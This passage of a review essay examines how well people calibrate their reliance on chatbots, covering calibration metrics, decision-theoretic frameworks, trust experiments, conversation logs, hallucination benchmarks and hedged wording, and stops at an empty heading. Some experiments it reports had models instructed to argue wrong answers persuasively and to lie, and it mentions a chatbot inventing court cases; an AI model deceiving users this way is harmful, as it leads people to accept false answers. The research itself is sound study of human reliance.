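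Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and one user gives each answer an 80% chance of being right. Their calibration error is zero, but their AUC is 0.5 (counting ties as half) because they cannot tell which 20 answers are wrong. Another user gives every right answer 60% and every wrong answer 50%. This user has a perfect AUC but a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. They could still accept every right answer and reject every wrong one by accepting only answers they rated above 55%.

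Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both qualities in language models and in people judging their answers. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability a model gave its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers, and 122 of them saw the models' ordinary explanations, with these results:

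| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but people reading the explanations got little of it. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' probabilities, mainly because people expected too many answers to be right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 0.29 whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

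Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more certain than their underlying probabilities warrant. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their ratings may make models too convincing. A model may also generate an answer first and then the text that best fits it, much as people talk up a choice they have already made.

The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that spanned the models' range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. This matters less for the AUC result, because people can rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be right without knowing its overall accuracy.

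Several newer studies measure how well models' confidence tracks their accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' AUCs on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models were overconfident on average. These results concern the models' own confidence, so they don't show whether people still overestimate chatbots as much as they did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

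*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) shows why a user should not simply adopt whatever confidence a chatbot states. It tested six leading models on a narrow task, judging the age of a writer. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. A user who perfectly matched the confidence of one of those five models would have been no better at spotting its errors.

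People's confidence in a chatbot also differs from their confidence in their own final answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers raised participants' accuracy from 63% to 69%, but their confidence in their own answers rose more, from 67% to 78%.

Better calibration and discrimination do not guarantee better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right improved on both measures, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

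### The best decision available

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people's decisions with the best ones they could have made. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and chooses the likelier one.

They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can produce contradictory diagnoses. The user in the 100-question example scored 78 and would have scored 80 by always following the AI, which suggests too little reliance. But in 14 of the user's 22 final errors, the AI was wrong and the user gave its answer, which suggests too much.

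Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They call the first the reliance level. It is the same as the switch fraction, which is 30 out of 44 for the user in the example. The table compares the user's score with the scores other policies would have earned on the same questions.

| Policy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 60 |
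| Follow it on 30 disagreements chosen at random | 73.6 on average |
| The user's actual choices | 78 |
| Always follow the AI | 80 |
| Follow it on the best possible choice of 30 disagreements | 90 |
| Follow it on exactly the 32 disagreements where it is right | 92 |

The figure for random choice counts the 48 questions that both got right, 30/44 of the 32 that only the AI got right, and 14/44 of the 12 that only the user got right:

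48 + (30/44 × 32) + (14/44 × 12) = 73.6

Guo and colleagues do not use this comparison, but it helps show whether the user had any skill at choosing when to follow the AI. The user got 4.4 more questions right than random choice would on average, while following the AI equally often, so the gain came from which advice they followed. This gain is weak evidence of skill, because someone choosing 30 disagreements at random would score 78 or more about one time in nine.

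The framework compares the user with someone who follows the AI in the same number of disagreements, 30, but makes the best possible choice of which ones, scoring 90. The gap between 92 and 90 is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between 90 and the user's 78 is the discrimination loss, caused by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most a rational person could gain over the better fixed policy, here 92 − 80 = 12. The user's reliance loss is 2/12, or 0.17, and their discrimination loss is 12/12, or 1. Encouraging the user to trust the AI a little more in general would address only the reliance loss.

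However, scoring 92 requires knowing in advance exactly when the AI is right, and even a rational person has only the available clues to go on. Suppose the AI names a source in 28 of the 44 disagreements and is right in 26 of them, but is right in only 6 of the 16 where it names no source. Someone who knew this should follow the AI when it names a source and otherwise keep their own answer, which would give 48 + 26 + 10 = 84 right answers.

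| What the user can know | Best policy in the 44 disagreements | Right answers | Verdict on the user's 30 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall records | Follow all 44 | 80 | Too few |
| Which answers name a source, and what that indicates | Follow 28 | 84 | Slightly too many |
| Which answers are right | Follow 32 | 92 | Slightly too few |

The user's behaviour is the same in every row. Whether it counts as over-reliance or under-reliance depends on what the user could have known, which researchers often have to estimate. The method affects the classification more obviously in *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for tracking trust during use. It places every session in the "under-trust" category at the start, so some of the under-trust it records comes from the design rather than the participants.

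Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, telling people to be more careful with AI is unlikely to help much, and they need better clues about which answers to doubt.

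In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person could barely have done better than by always following it. Researchers can learn little from such a study about whether people and AI can do better together than apart. In the last experiment, on predicting re-arrest, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Giving a first answer may help people follow advice at a better rate without helping them recognise which advice is good.

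When nearly every question is different, researchers cannot observe how often an AI is right on questions just like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main analyses therefore use a benchmark close to hindsight, which they describe as an upper bound. Against this benchmark, people can look worse at telling good advice from bad because of errors no one could have avoided. They report that their conclusions also held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower and more realistic benchmark.

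The framework also assumes that a person must choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who settles on a number between the two. Applying it requires a record of what the person would have answered alone, which researchers lack for many chatbot users.

### A human expert of equal ability

Kneer, Loi and Christen (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, propose comparing trust in an AI with trust in a human expert who has the same relevant abilities. By this standard, someone who trusts a pharmacist more than an equally capable chatbot is too cautious about the chatbot, and someone who trusts the chatbot more is too trusting of it.

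Researchers can then compare a person's trust score for an AI with the same person's score for an equally good human, without needing to know what accuracy a score of five out of seven stands for. In experiments with 1,276 people across five areas of AI use, about half trusted the AI and the human equally. How closely trust in the two matched varied considerably between areas, so a result about medical AI may not apply to other uses.

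HERA suggests that such results can show where people are most likely to trust AI too much or too little, but this holds only if their trust in the human is about right. Suppose a pharmacist and a chatbot both answer 80% of dose questions correctly. Someone who expects 95% from both passes this test, although they are overconfident about both. Someone who expects 95% from the pharmacist and 80% from the chatbot fails it and seems to trust AI too little, although they judged the chatbot correctly.

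*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment with a simulated chemical plant in which participants gave human support an average trust rating of 78.75 and AI support 66.75. They also underestimated highly reliable support, putting its reliability at about 75% on average. Raising trust in the AI to match trust in the human would remove the difference in trust, but people could still underestimate the reliability of both. Researchers may therefore want to compare trust in an AI with its actual reliability as well as with trust in a human.

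People may also have good reasons to trust two equally able advisers differently. Kneer, Loi and Christen found that participants held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. A patient might prefer a pharmacist who is answerable for mistakes to a chatbot that is just as accurate. The patient would be misjudging the chatbot's accuracy only if they expected it to be wrong more often than the pharmacist. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking one question about how accurate people expect an adviser to be and another about how willing they are to depend on it.

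### When nobody can mark the answer

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration works only for what decision theorists call small-world problems. In these, people know the options and possible outcomes, and they either know the probabilities, as with a fair die, or could find them out, as with the side effects of a new drug. In large-world problems, people may not know all the options or outcomes, or even what they want, and more data may not remove the uncertainty. Choosing a career is a plausible example. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory to such cases.

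In these cases researchers may have no stable standard, because an AI can change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which the user would judge it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the best-paid job they could get and, after talking with it for an hour, decide that free evenings matter more. The advice may then look good by their new aim even if it looks bad by their original one. Benk and Sokol say that experiments usually avoid this problem by fixing the goal in advance.

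They also see trusting an AI as only one way to handle a difficult decision. People can also follow a rule, take a small step they can reverse, or delegate the choice to someone else. Asking whether someone trusted the AI's recommendation appropriately leaves out whether they should have delegated the choice at all. The hiker caught in the storm might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, even if the tool had measured the paths accurately.

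Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should define decisions more fully. Experimenters, they say, can call people's decisions biased or flawed only if participants could in principle have worked out the best decision from the information they had. It would be unfair to mark someone down for carrying an umbrella on a dry day if the forecast had made that sensible.

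Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score each outcome, and enough about the probabilities to form a reasonable belief. Hullman and colleagues show why scoring matters with the example of deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

If *q* is the chance of a delay, the expected score is 0.5 − 1.5*q* for booking and −0.5 + 1.3*q* for not booking, so not booking is better when *q* is above about 36%. Suppose an AI predicts "no delay" and the chance of delay is 40%. The prediction is more likely right than wrong, and a traveller may be perfectly calibrated about it, but should still not book. Someone who had never seen the scores could not be expected to know that not booking was better.

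Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Twenty-five scored people's answers by a different rule from the one that determined their pay.

The same objection applies to other experiments. Participants in the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, for example, did not know how often the AI was wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants received a fixed payment and could judge only from the questions and explanations. These studies can still show that people followed wrong advice or expected the AI to be right more often than it was, but not that they reasoned badly from the information they had.

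Benk and Sokol agree that many studies leave the decision underspecified, but they think Hullman and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from this. If researchers can criticise only fully specified decisions, they will have little to say about the decisions people find hardest. Benk and Sokol object similarly that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. Much of the difficulty in real decisions is in working out the options and aims.

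Hullman and colleagues can reply that leaving a decision vague in a laboratory doesn't make it realistic. Participants may guess differently about what the researchers want, and their guesses may not match the goals they have at home. Researchers who want to learn about people's own goals can study those goals descriptively, then use what they find to define the decision in a later experiment. Anyone who rejects this standard for judging decisions should defend another one with equal care.

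This is a good reply as long as people's goals stay fairly stable. If a conversation with an AI changes their goals, measuring them beforehand does not settle whether the old or the new ones should count. Benk and Sokol's alternative has the same problem. It judges a decision by how well it represented the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy, so someone still has to say which goals those are. Benk and Sokol admit that it may also seem absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success because the reasoning behind it was sound.

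The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and Hullman and colleagues accept descriptive research on other problems. They disagree mainly about whether researchers can call a decision good or bad when they cannot fully define the problem.

### A drug dose and a relationship

Researchers can apply all the standards to a question such as "What is the maximum daily dose of this painkiller for an adult?" They can look up the answer, ask users how likely the chatbot is to be right, and compare the chatbot with pharmacists. They can also weigh each mistake by the harm it would do, since an overdose is much worse than an untreated headache.

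A user can also check the packet. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong, and they consider a wrong dose 100 times as bad as the trouble of checking. The expected loss from not checking is then 5, compared with 1 for checking, so they should check even though they rightly trust the answer. This supports Benk and Sokol's point that users have options besides trusting or rejecting advice. But it also shows that researchers can sometimes address that point by adding an option to a well-defined problem, as Hullman and colleagues would want.

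Advice about a relationship is harder to judge, partly because it may be unclear what the user is asking for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the subjective personal questions people ask language models, includes the request "Do you think our relationship will be better". Two human annotators classed it as a request to evaluate something, while a language model tended to class such requests as requests to interpret something.

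Researchers could turn the request into a forecast by asking whether the couple will still be together in a year. With enough forecasts, they could calculate calibration error and AUC. But a user who is told the relationship will fail may leave because of the forecast, making it come true. The chatbot could then look accurate even if the couple would have stayed together without the forecast. And if the couple does stay together, that doesn't show that staying was good for either of them.

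Comparing the chatbot with an equally able human counsellor leaves the same difficulty, because researchers would first have to decide what makes a counsellor able. They might measure how many clients stay with their partners, how satisfied clients are later, or how well clients understand their own reasons. These measures could give different results. For example, a client who has just left a harmful relationship might do badly on the first and well on the others.

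Researchers can still judge parts of the advice. A chatbot may misstate divorce law or misreport what the user said about a partner, and users can trust those statements too much in the ordinary sense. To assess the decision itself, researchers could ask people about their aims before the conversation, right after it and some months later. If someone's choice fits their aims at all three times, researchers can reasonably argue that the advice served them well. If the aims changed, researchers can report how well the choice fits each set of aims, but a single calibration score would hide the differences.

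## Whether people rely on chatbots too much or too little

Psychologists had evidence of people relying on algorithms both too much and too little before ChatGPT existed. Some experiments found that people abandon good algorithms, and others found that people follow algorithms more readily than they follow other people. Recent experiments with chatbots mostly show people accepting wrong answers, but the researchers usually made the chatbot wrong much more often than it would be in ordinary use.

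### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

The best-known evidence of under-reliance comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who called it algorithm aversion. Participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

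Dropping an algorithm after an error can be sensible, since the error is evidence about its reliability. It was a mistake in these experiments because participants had also seen that the alternative was worse.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and moved their answers further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

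Automation bias is an idea from earlier research on people who work with automated aids. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, say it covers errors of commission and omission. A chatbot user makes an error of commission by taking a wrong dose that the chatbot recommends, and an error of omission by never asking about alcohol because the answer didn't mention it. Automation bias is always an error, but preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's is often correct.

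Feedback on an algorithm's performance explains part of the conflict between the findings on aversion and appreciation. Aversion was strongest after people had watched the algorithm perform and seen it fail. People who have not seen its errors have less reason to doubt it.

Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Someone may think that software forecasts better than a stranger but worse than they do themselves.

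Expertise can lead people to rely on algorithms too little. In the same research, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experts are better placed to notice bad recommendations, but they may also reject good ones because they are too sure of their own judgement.

Studies comparing AI and human advisers still have conflicting results. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which people trusted identical security advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a cybersecurity adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. But these human advisers were other participants writing their own arguments, so the model may simply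 have argued better. The Utrecht study changed only the stated source of the advice, and its human source was an expert.

Users don't seem to abandon chatbots after seeing them err, although algorithm aversion would predict that they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the users among them had come across such answers. Asked how these affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some respondents apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Trust may often survive partly because people can use a chatbot for many tasks. Someone who finds a made-up reference can stop asking for references and still use the chatbot to shorten emails.

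### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, using seven questions that are easy to get wrong by answering quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

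In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and a tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. Of two further studies, one added a 30-second time limit and the other added payment for right answers and immediate feedback. The table shows how often people who had consulted the chatbot gave its answer as their own.

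| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Without the bonus and feedback, participants followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. With both, they rejected wrong advice twice as often and accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at choosing which advice to follow. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so their result can't show which of the two helped.

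The four-in-five rate of following wrong advice overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and participants working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It fell to 31.5% on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong and rose to 71.0% where it was set to be right. Both figures include questions on which people never consulted the chatbot.

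Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Participants were more likely to follow wrong advice if they reported more trust in AI, and less likely if they did better on a short reasoning test.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. In their analysis of all three studies, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time, gave the correct answer instead 20% of the time, and otherwise gave a different wrong answer. Shaw and Nave count everyone who adopted the wrong answer as having surrendered, even someone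 who worked through the chatbot's explanation and failed to find the mistake.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* examined what people learn over several conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 tried to persuade participants of an assigned answer to questions on subjects such as physics and probability. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the always-right assistant's answers 67% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's 21% of the time. Participants who didn't get that feedback accepted the always-right assistant's answers 38% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's 48% of the time. Apparently, they could not tell from the conversations alone whether to believe their assistant.

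An assistant's good record can also lead people to accept its wrong answers. In the first of the four experiments, 24 participants had an assistant that was right four times in a row, which gave them good reason to trust it. It then argued for a wrong answer to a question they had felt unsure about, and all but one of them accepted it. People generally started out trusting and lost trust when they saw errors, which fits both appreciation before errors and aversion after them. But the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so participants probably accepted wrong answers more often than they would have accepted an ordinary assistant's honest mistakes.

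People can also decline to answer, which questions with only two options don't measure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

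Paying people for accuracy reduced their reliance on AI only slightly. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Those with access to AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 2% for unpaid participants with AI and 41% for paid participants without it. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now often do, made little difference.

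Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how much people feel they need to know before they answer. A simpler explanation is that it makes them feel they know more. Under the payment rule, participants should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without it. People that confident have no reason to say "I don't know", so their mistake was believing the advice.

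Participants also could not easily have known that chatbots were unreliable on film details. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some of their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. The experiments are good evidence of what happens when a chatbot is unexpectedly unreliable, but they were not designed to measure how often chatbots are.

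### Advice about people's own lives

In the largest recent trial of personal advice from a chatbot, most people said they followed the advice, but the trial could not separate good advice from bad. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice.

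In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, presumably suggestions about their hobbies. Many people will apparently say this after any long, friendly conversation. Participants may have counted a small step, or something they already meant to do. Giving the model participants' personal details raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People were not clearly less likely to follow advice with higher stakes, which the researchers judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

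None of this shows over-reliance. An automatic filter caught potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and a review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Most of the advice was therefore probably safe to follow, though it may not have been useful. At the follow-up, people who had received personal advice had no better well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies.

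Other evidence suggests that people pay some attention to the reasons a chatbot gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. People can judge an argument for themselves, but doing so would not protect them from a well-argued factual mistake.

### What users do next in real conversations

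Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied records of real conversations rather than experiments, in which researchers choose the questions and the errors. They took 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release.

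A language model then sorted the users' messages. A pair qualified if the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. This left 368,644 pairs, or 75.3%. Suppose a chatbot replies that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice gives that date is checking, and one who replies that the notice gives Monday is challenging. A user who carries on without doing either is accepting, even if they don't express agreement.

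Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers and accepted the rest. But in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. Such sceptical conversations were more common when users wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). One reason may be that people often discover errors in computer code when it fails to run.

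Biswas and Lin also looked at what the answers gave users to check. They flagged 31.9% of answers as invoking an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% included an explicit web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because in a small manual check only about two-thirds of the flagged answers really invoked one. Correcting for that gives roughly 21%, still about 16 times the share with an address. The 1.33% may be too low, because the saved records can lack links that users saw. For example, 40% of the recorded Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source.

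Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it invoked an authority or expressed uncertainty. These associations may not be causal, since an answer on a disputed topic may both cite experts and attract questions.

The 28.7% is not a rate of appropriate reliance, because the logs don't record whether the accepted answers were right, what users privately believed, or whether they checked the answers elsewhere. Someone who moves on to another question may be convinced, doubtful or no longer interested, and may have looked at the packet or opened another browser tab. Ryser and colleagues cite an industry survey in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI-generated content, but that figure depends on what people remember and admit.

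The same logs could come from users who question every wrong answer or from users who miss most of them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 qualifying answers are wrong and that users question 287 of the 1,000. Those 287 could include all 100 wrong answers. But if users question answers regardless of whether they are right, they will question only about 29 of the wrong ones and miss the other 71.

Questioning a chatbot is also a weaker check than verifying its answer. When a user asks "Are you sure?", or a lawyer asks ChatGPT whether the court cases it invented are real, the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. Biswas and Lin needed a next message to classify, so the records also leave out anyone who read an answer and closed the window, such as the person with the headache who asks one question and takes the tablet.

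The language model that sorted the messages made some errors. In a sample, one reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

### Why the right amount of reliance changes

How much someone should rely on a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong and on whether it admits when it doesn't know. Leading models differ greatly in the second respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. Models can decline to answer. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

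Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it does not answer correctly. The lowest rate on the test was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, which does not mean that 59% of all Astra's answers were wrong.

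A model with a high hallucination rate can even be the safer one to believe. Two imaginary models, each facing 100 questions, show how.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/96 = 6% |
| Model B | 30 | 7 | 63 | 7/70 = 10% | 7/37 = 19% |

Model A nearly always answers, and is nearly always right. Model B declines most questions, and almost a fifth of the answers it does give are wrong. When Model B declines, its users learn that they should look elsewhere. Users of Model A rarely get that signal, so its few errors look just like its other answers.

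Real results show a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. So it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is over half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8%, which a model can achieve by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know.

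These figures also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the net score, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the best score was 67, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but this is not strictly comparable because the questions had changed in between.

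The test uses difficult questions and measures what models recall, so its percentages don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use, where many can search the web. But a user who learned in 2025 to distrust a chatbot's answers on obscure facts may now be rejecting answers that are usually right. Someone who switches from a model that usually admits ignorance to one that usually guesses has to become less trusting, even though the two chatbots may look much the same on the screen.

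## Whether warnings, stated uncertainty and sources improve calibration

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, and some also hedge doubtful answers or link to sources. These features could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they could just raise or lower people's trust in every answer. As with RAIR and RSR, the important measure is the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. A warning that lowers both rates by the same amount reduces over-reliance without making people more discerning.

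A feature can widen this gap if it appears mainly with wrong answers, or if it prompts people to check or think and so find the errors themselves. A disclaimer under every answer can help only in the second way.

### General disclaimers

Researchers in Germany had 508 adults read a chat between a user and a chatbot, ChatAI, about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer made no clear difference to how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It lowered their ratings of objectivity, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly linked to all three ratings.

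More than half the participants (55%) failed a memory check on what they had read about the data sources. The results were much the same when these participants were excluded, so inattention does not fully explain the lack of effect.

Everything the chatbot said in this experiment was true, so if the disclaimer had lowered trust, it would have made people trust accurate information less. To test whether a warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to show them both.

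### Hedged wording

In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how stated uncertainty affects reliance, using 404 American online workers and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

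The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The figures come from the researchers' fitted models.

| Answers shown | AI right | AI wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in this group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
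| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| No AI answers shown | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

Hedges somewhat reduced people's agreement with right answers and reduced their agreement with wrong answers more. But Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong. Hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

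Overall, people who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. People without AI got 74.2% right, about the same as those who saw hedges, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

A more accurate chatbot could lower people's accuracy by hedging at random. In the first-person group, hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way elsewhere, hedges would raise overall accuracy only if more than 26% (3.0/11.4) of the hedged answers were wrong. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a chatbot that is right 95% of the time should hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong.

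For stated uncertainty to improve users' calibration, a model has to express doubt when there is reason to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models it tested systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, and leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. Users seem to notice hedges. In the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users were slightly more likely to question an answer that expressed uncertainty.

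### Scores and highlighting

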